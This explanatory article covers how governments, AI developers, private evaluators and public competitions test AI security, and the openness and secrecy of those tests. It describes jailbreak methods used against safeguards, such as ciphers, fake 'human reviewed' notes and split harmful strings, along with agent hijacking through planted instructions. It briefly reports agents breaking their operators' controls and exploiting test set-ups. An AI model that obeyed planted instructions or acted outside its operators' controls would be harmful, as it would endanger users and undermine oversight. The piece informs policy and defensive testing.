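# Open-door and closed-door evaluation of AI security, and the public-private partnerships that run it

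## What is an AI security evaluation, and when is it open-door or closed-door?

An AI security evaluation is a structured test of what attacks an AI system can carry out, or how well the system and its safeguards resist attack. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to try to stop people misusing a model. Governments, AI companies, private testing organisations and universities run these tests, usually in some combination. A few tests are open to any adult who signs up, while in the most closed ones the public may not learn which companies took part.

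### What the tests measure

A test of attacking ability gives a model a target and records how far it gets. One recent target is Zero Energy, a simulated company network (a "cyber range") that belongs to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke in and reached the goal in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection and no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator in the network's research division. Nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

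In these tests, the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. No security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended. The results also depend on the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and computing budget that testers use to run a model. UK AISI noted that better software around the model or a bigger computing budget could have improved the results.

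In a test of safeguards, the tester attacks the model as an adversary would, and the model should refuse. This is called red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-stakes example, the pilot of a programme called ARIA (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2024, volunteers tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and TV guide reveal spoilers. The procedure is the same when the stakes are high. OpenAI, for example, has described working with government testers to red-team its safeguards against biological misuse.

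The remaining kind of test concerns a deployed system, which RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines as a model plus the interface, data, filters and setting in which people use it. One model can be part of many systems with different risks. The systems that worry testers most at present are agents, which act on a user's behalf with tools such as a browser or an email account. An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions where it will read them. For example, a user might ask an agent to sort the day's mail when one of the messages contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A hijacking test checks whether the agent obeys. The attack can work even if neither the user nor the model's developer has done anything wrong.

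Gray Swan Arena, a public platform for attacking AI agents, runs competitions of this sort. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, the presenter explained that testing against a fixed list of known attacks is not enough because real attackers adjust to the defence they face, so a good score can give false comfort. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST, asked industry how it measures security weaknesses in AI agents, MeriTalk reported. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about those threats is holding back adoption.

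A result of one kind is weak evidence about the others. A model may be a strong attacker but refuse nearly every harmful request, or the reverse. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) also separate attacks on agents from attacks by agents. They criticize existing tests of cyber ability as hard to repeat or compare, because they have tended to be one-offs.

Whatever the target, testers choose from a fairly small set of methods. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists those that the institute uses:

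- automated question sets, which a second model marks against an expert's grading guide;
- tasks for agents, often in the form of "capture the flag", where the agent must find a string hidden in a target computer;
- red teaming by specialists;
- studies of whether people do a task better with the AI than with, say, a search engine.

Automated tests are quick and broad, but UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Red teaming goes deeper but costs more, and testers usually try each scenario only once. The institute therefore planned to start with automated tests that take a few days, then bring in specialists for several weeks if the results were alarming. A test provides only a snapshot, and the institute thought the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

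### Who takes part

Developers supply the models and decide who else gets to test them. Outside testing of the leading companies' models typically happens because the company has opted in or is paying for it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), industry staff described relying heavily on internal evaluations, which outsiders rarely see.

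Governments know things about real attackers that companies don't. AISI notes that assessing how an AI system might contribute to a serious attack often requires highly sensitive information about who would attack and how. A state body is better placed to hold that information. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, arguing that these companies face hostile states that no single firm can handle alone.

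Governments also have legal powers, though they use them unevenly. The EU's AI Act regulates both models and systems. In the United States, testing before release is voluntary: a presidential order of June 2026 asked companies to hand over their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nor is the American testing body large. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, by the account in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). (By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of what people have written about its tests uses the older name.)

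Private evaluators bring testing skill. They are third parties, meaning they are separate from the company whose model they test, and many specialise. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in areas including long autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking, and gave the assessors secure access to early versions of the model. The tests included one from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task an AI can complete, and one from SecureBio on virology. Some evaluators are commercial, such as Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits to AI companies and governments. Some of its employees helped write *AI Security Priorities*, which discloses that the firm could profit from the paper's recommendations.

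*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the most advanced models have probably a few hundred full-time staff dedicated to evaluating their safety, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. Conventional security auditing, which checks a company's networks and procedures, is a much older and larger trade, and some leading developers also buy it.

Universities contribute new methods and much of the criticism of existing ones. Stanford, for example, produced HELM, a test suite whose prompts, model outputs and scoring are all public. Turning a research idea into a test whose results mean the same thing each time it is run is separate work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns much of this work to the independent testers.

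A single evaluation may need several of these parties. Zero Energy used OpenAI's models, the US security company SpecterOps helped UK AISI build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences.

### "Open-door" and "closed-door"

Neither "open-door" nor "closed-door" has a settled definition, though "closed-door" does appear in print. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticizes "closed-door pre-deployment testing by a few select organizations". Pre-deployment testing is done before a model's release. METR objected partly to the secrecy and partly to the timing, because thieves can steal a model, and staff can misuse it, well before the public gets it. METR still thought such testing was probably necessary, but not sufficient.

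Other writers use the phrase more loosely. IEEE Spectrum used "behind closed doors" to describe red-teaming exercises in which companies hire contractors, have them sign nondisclosure agreements and report the results in broad terms. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, applied the phrase to the government's framework for testing, not to any particular test. "Open-door" has no comparable history as its opposite.

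An open-door evaluation can be defined as one that outsiders can join, inspect or repeat, and whose results anyone can read. A closed-door evaluation is one that selected testers run under restricted access, and the public cannot see the test material, methods or results.

Many evaluations are neither fully open-door nor fully closed-door, so it is more useful to ask which parts of an evaluation are open. Outsiders could not try Zero Energy themselves, for example, but they can read what happened, what it cost and a long list of reasons for caution.

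### Four parts of openness

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content (the questions, answers and scoring) and its design (what it is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does), and they recommend hiding the content while publishing the design. A security evaluation also depends a good deal on the testers and their access to the model, so four parts are worth separating: who may test, whether the test material is public, how much of the model the testers see, and what is published afterwards.

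Evaluations differ in who may take part, from the developer's own staff, to contractors and invited institutes, to the general public. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, argues for allowing more people to test widely used AI systems because these systems have too many possible flaws for one company's team to find. The ARIA pilot was open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. Public tests can also involve experts. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests hybrid exercises as one option, in which members of the public and specialists learn from each other's discoveries. Organisers can also restrict who takes part in a later round. After the ARIA pilot, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner held a second exercise at a security conference, with testers picked from the pilot's 30 highest scorers.

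Test material is public if outsiders can read the questions or obtain the target. A test is held-out if its items are kept from developers, usually to prevent contamination, in which test items or answers end up in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Here too, an evaluator can publish some parts and keep others private. NIST's long-running test of face recognition software uses data that the vendors never see, but NIST publishes the protocols and detailed results. UK AISI has released Inspect, the software it writes its tests in, for anyone to use, without having to release the tests.

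The access level is how much of the model the testers can see. It ranges from the model's outputs only ("black-box") to its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) and other internals ("white-box"). Intermediate access can include non-public tools and details of how safeguards operate, which AISI credits OpenAI and Anthropic with providing for work on safeguards. More access can make an evaluation more thorough and its results easier to interpret. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that outsiders may misread a company's figures if they don't know whether the company ran its tests on a specially trained variant of the model.

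An evaluator can change what it publishes without changing its testing. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed, although its internal work continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The pre-release review that followed from the June order is even more closed. Its framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether they participated. The argument for this secrecy, described in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, is that the review gives the government early warning of new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The same article acknowledges that nobody uses a secret method to approve medicines or cars.

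Here is how four real evaluations compare.

| | ARIA pilot | Zero Energy | Tests of OpenAI's safeguards | White House pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Any adult US resident | UK AISI | CAISI and UK AISI | US government |
| Is the test material public? | Scenarios, yes | Described in a report | In outline | No |
| How much of the model testers see | Outputs | Model with cyber safeguards off | Non-public tools and safeguard details | Undisclosed |
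| What is published | Set-up and findings | Results, costs and caveats | Selected examples | Nothing required |
| Source | Kennedy and colleagues | AISI, Help Net Security | OpenAI, AISI | CBS News |

The ARIA pilot is the most open of these to testers, but its volunteers could see only the model's answers. Government institutes ran both of the evaluations known to have involved more than ordinary access, with the developer's cooperation. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern isn't surprising, because a company willing to show its safeguards to a government team has obvious reasons not to show them to 457 volunteers it doesn't know.

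### Open-weight models are a separate matter

"Open-door" is easy to confuse with "open-weight", which describes a model rather than an evaluation. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only by sending requests through an interface that the developer controls. Both kinds of model undergo both open-door and closed-door evaluations.

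UK AISI has tested open-weight models on its own cyber ranges, for example, and reports that they lagged the best models by 6 to 10 months in its internal 2025 evaluations. Anyone could download the models, but the tests were in-house. Gray Swan Arena does the opposite when it invites the public to attack unreleased models. OpenAI used both approaches for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It invited assessors to check its safety work and also held a public red-teaming contest with $500,000 in prizes. As Tech Policy Press noted, OpenAI asked entrants for vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before.

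In principle, open weights make an evaluation easier to repeat because an outsider can get the same model, but the outsider has to know which model was tested. A group of government institutes jointly tested two agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. One agent ran on an open-weight model and the other on a closed one, but AISI's published account refers to the models only as Model A and Model B.

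Whether a model is open or proprietary can still affect whether it gets a closed-door test. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House review covers proprietary models with the strongest cyber abilities and leaves out open ones. That exemption will be harder to defend if open-weight models come close to closed ones in hacking ability, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

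## What do governments and developers test behind closed doors, and what do they publish?

Most of what the public knows about closed-door testing comes from two blog posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. Each describes about a year of work with CAISI and UK AISI, in which government teams attacked the company's systems and the company fixed the vulnerabilities they found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives more figures, while Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains in more detail how the attacks worked.

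### From agreement to retest

The testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the developer and a government institute. OpenAI was one of the first companies to reach agreements with both institutes. Anthropic began with consultations, which grew into an arrangement that gave testers access at several stages of a model's development.

The developer then decides how much to show. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. For this work OpenAI provided:

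- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails;
- its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse;
- the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the option of switching off particular protections, so that testers could attack the remaining ones separately.

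OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic similarly gave its testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They also saw live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that sort messages into harmful and harmless, so they could tell whether a change of wording had brought them closer to getting through.

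Real attackers have none of this. OpenAI points out that some of the flaws UK AISI found would have been much harder to find without the extra access and expertise. The number of flaws found this way is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public product was.

The best-documented attack is on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped its team learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for security flaws, and found two new ones. The product's other protections seemed to make these flaws useless on their own, but the team got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computers that the agent could reach in that session, and posed as the user on other websites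 where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but people were already using the product by then. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts the 50% figure was based on, or whether CAISI attacked the product again after the fix.

The biological work did include repeated retests. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week from May through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many different harmful requests. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers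 further. A few of the gaps were configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

By the end of the test, UK AISI could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many moderation flags. Outside the test, those flags would probably have got the attacker banned.

Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against jailbreaks. Attackers could get past the classifiers entirely by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers, or broke a dangerous string into innocent-looking pieces scattered through a longer text. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying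 weakness rather than patch a single flaw. The testers also built software that automatically developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published.

Anthropic did not publish success rates, the number of flaws or repair times. It did conclude that testers who stay for months learn the system well enough to find complex flaws that a single evaluation would miss. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion.

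Nearly all of this comes from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the work in a few paragraphs and referred readers to the two posts for details. NIST (2025) did the same two weeks later. The governments have therefore confirmed that the tests took place and led to improvements, but OpenAI is the only source for the numbers. Both companies also had reason to pick examples that ended well. Still, OpenAI disclosed that government testers could hijack its users' sessions half the time, which a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer.

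### The agreements of May 2026

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which neither company had mentioned in 2025. Evaluators from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes. A classified setting lets these experts use what they know about real attackers, but it limits what anyone can say afterwards.

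NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The announcement did not list the evaluations, so the figure shows little beyond the amount of work CAISI had done. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency, although they gave NIST access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

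White House officials soon had CAISI take down the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI security, the Wall Street Journal reported in an article carried by Hindustan Times. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also describes the removal and adds that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. Neither outlet reported that the agreements had ended. The text of the announcement is still available on a press-release service.

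### The American turn to secrecy

President Trump signed that order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to tell anyone else.

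The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get it before the public does. Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence.

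A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, but it does not mention CAISI, which had been doing much of this work.

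About a week later, it became public that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security. Some other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers.

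The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman's reply did not address the instruction, but other evidence supports the story. At the end of June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about the reports and asked them to allow the research to be published, according to a statement from Senator Budd's office (2026). In the letter, Budd praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November, Associated Press reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

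That was slightly too broad. On 23 July the two institutes had published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

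| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. Its own safeguards did not block any of the offensive work. As with Zero Energy, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, and nobody was defending the network. The published comparison named the Chinese models but not the American ones, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. This was the sort of comparison Budd had asked for, and because the American models were unnamed, it was unlikely to embarrass their developers.

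On 3 August, a White House official said that the new framework's voluntary tests of hacking ability were final but did not explain what they would measure or how the results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). CBS News reported the same confirmation in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

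Everything else about the framework comes from leaks. Officials went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings described it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Various officials carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release.

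The government learns more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but this leaves less time to fix problems. At the weekly pace that UK AISI and OpenAI kept in 2025, 30 days would allow about four rounds of attack and repair. Their work on biological safeguards lasted at least three months.

Some companies knew much more about the White House's AI framework than others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They asked, among other things, that developers be allowed to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference. The White House agreed, Campus Technology reported, citing Politico. Semafor noted that companies that officials had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join a scheme whose rules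 they hadn't read. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reported that even those at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document and were largely working from memory. It also reported that the final text had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that their unreleased models cause.

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

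The reviews are also only partly voluntary, because a company that declines one still has to deal with a government that can restrict its models and is a large potential customer. In the same month as the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported. The administration had also used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision, although CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline.

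### What has happened since

CAISI, now called CAISSI, has kept publishing methods. On 16 October it issued ten practices with the NSA and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies defined a new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.) If an outsider has hijacked the agent, its actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies advise testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

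The same month, the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically scored around 50%, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models still answered most of the questions they recognised as possibly dangerous. On 24 November, the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a person gets from an AI model beyond what they already know.

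So outsiders can read and criticise the centre's advice on testing, but they can't see its findings on named American models or check whether it follows that advice.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Leading developers have promised to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord signed in September, which makes the centre's role harder to define.

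Britain has continued to publish more, including the Zero Energy results for two named OpenAI models. By July, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's reports for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may still have found some, since developers choose what goes into their reports.

British access is not guaranteed, however. In September, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Only selected American organisations could use that model, but the same had been true of its predecessor, Mythos 5, which UK AISI did get to test (that test went badly wrong). Neither side has explained why the two models were treated differently. UK AISI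 can still find flaws if it receives the model later, but that will be too late for Anthropic to repair the safeguards before anyone uses the model. The American framework might have helped, since governments could in principle be trusted partners. Nobody outside knows whether foreign governments qualify, and Britain did not answer Axios' questions about it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

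### Should the results be classified?

A detailed test of hacking ability is partly a list of attacks worth automating. Campus Technology criticizes the framework but accepts that publishing such a test could help malicious actors judge and improve their own systems. Even a score alone might help them choose a tool. Readers of the July assessment learned that Kimi K3 would help with an attack without objecting.

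Another reason for secrecy is to protect what the government knows about attackers. If officials base a test on what they know a hostile state is attempting, publishing the test reveals that knowledge to the state. Developers also need some confidentiality because they are handing over unreleased products.

These are good reasons to hide test material, but weaker reasons to hide results indefinitely. Publishing the ChatGPT Agent attack before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless, but the fix took a day and OpenAI described the attack in September, so that example supports a short delay. The ability to hack is a harder case, because no patch removes it from a model that people already have. Yet CAISI and UK AISI published scores, success rates and the names of their tests for Kimi K3 without publishing any usable exploits. ExploitBench came from a university, though, so the example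 doesn't prove that officials could say as much about a test built on secret intelligence.

The most specific criticism comes from Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is equipped to catch a mistake. A threshold that is too high would let a dangerous model through without review, one that is too low would delay harmless models, and the public would have no way to find out about either error.

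Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies concerned, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. Trusted partners get the strongest models before anyone else, but hospitals and power companies currently can't look up how to qualify.

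The first proposal would make mistakes easier to catch without revealing any secrets. But the laboratories would be independent only of the developers, not of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An extra assessor also takes time, which is difficult when the whole review lasts 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists' other plan is further removed from government. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the testing by CAISI and UK AISI, though they also need the developer's consent to test a model before release.

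Neither plan would do much for people who defend ordinary networks or choose which model to buy. Campus Technology points out that they will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how two models compare. Without those facts, a buyer gains little from knowing that a model went through the review. A hospital that learned of a jump in hacking ability could install software updates sooner, but it can't act on a classified score.

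In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain in an unclassified document how it will judge models, who decides, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. Anything really sensitive would go in a classified annex. This split looks like the better default because it protects the exploits and the intelligence, and makes officials justify each thing they hold back.

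Secrecy also creates a security problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering details of unreleased models and of vulnerabilities in federal systems gives attackers a more valuable target. Classification limits who may read the material, but a determined attacker could still steal it.

### Why the review leaves out open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose. The models that worry Washington most include the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as Fortune (2026) observed, and the review does not cover them.

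Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework is a way for companies to cooperate before release, and was never the right tool for Chinese models. A voluntary scheme works on companies that want the government's goodwill, and a Chinese developer has little reason to seek it. Restrictions on who may use Chinese models would have to come through other powers, such as export rules or government purchasing.

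There are also policy arguments for favouring open models. Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open-weight models help AI's security as well as its development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

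Hoefer explains why a voluntary review would not catch Kimi K3, but not why it should exclude American companies with open-weight models. Fortune reported that some of these companies don't know whether they could submit a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with the open ones, but the technical argument doesn't depend on his support. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a test before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

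Critics disagree about who gains commercially. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Fortune reports that some in the industry expect customers to turn instead to closed models they regard as "government-approved". Customers would need to know which models have passed, but developers can't easily advertise approval while the government keeps both the participants and the results secret.

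Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The government can already test these models without anyone's permission once they are public, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then it can only warn people. The Decoder reported that UK AISI estimates open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that the NSA measures in secret today will be in a model that anyone can download within about half a year, so defenders have about that long to prepare.

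## What do tests open to outsiders find?

In two large public competitions, outsiders broke every model tested, and some of their attacks worked on several companies' models. In smaller exercises run with governments, a plain question was often enough to make a model fail. None of these tests precisely measures how secure a particular model is, because volunteers choose what to attack and how often. Several of the tests were also much less open at the end than at the start.

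### Exercises run with governments

NIST chose the ARIA pilot's tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. NIST (2025) told the volunteers that film spoilers stood for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Recipes that ignored a dietary restriction stood for the risks of personalised AI, and invented landmarks stood for confident false statements. Five organisations submitted seven applications. An application failed if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

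The results were hard to judge. NIST's annotators reviewed 508 conversations, and their first decisions included 185 guardrail violations, 445 non-violations and 111 where they could not tell. After calibration, NIST counted 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a failure rate of 18%. These figures combine red teaming with scripted prompts and ordinary use, so they don't show how often the volunteers succeeded.

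NIST published separate risk scores for some applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst. One travel planner scored 0.72 on the scripted prompts and 2.88 under red teaming, as one would expect if human attackers find problems that a script misses. But one meal planner scored 6.30 on its script and only 3.39 under red teaming, so red teaming is not always the harsher test.

The second exercise took place in October 2024 alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. Its testers were top scorers from the pilot. According to Kennedy and colleagues, four model owners submitted office software built on generative AI. Two teams tried to produce failures in six risk categories and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for attackers.

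Kennedy and colleagues call the results scientifically significant but don't report them. The best-known figure comes from The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which reported that around 40 researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards in two days. Without the underlying report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 were or how many were variations on the same method.

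The Decoder also reported that the government withheld the findings for political reasons. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), appears to concern the same exercise and partly supports this account. The testers wrote a report documenting their exploits, but it never came out. The participant noted that the date was January 2025, when the US administration changed, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish who stopped the report or why.

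Singapore published much more. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence to test four language models for cultural bias in English and the languages of nine Asian countries. The exercise tested whether safeguards hold up outside English, though bias is not a security flaw in the usual sense. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds: a half-day session for 54 invited experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and a 12-day online challenge with 308 participants.

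The experts were instructed to act like ordinary users, and 86.1% of their successes took a single prompt. Questions that invited a flattering answer worked particularly well. The models often named a place when asked which Chinese city was the richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, though IMDA partly attributes this to how well the experts knew each language.

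Some of those successes are doubtful. IMDA acknowledges that a few prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and that the model may have picked whichever came first. Reversing the order would have shown whether it did, but nobody had done that yet.

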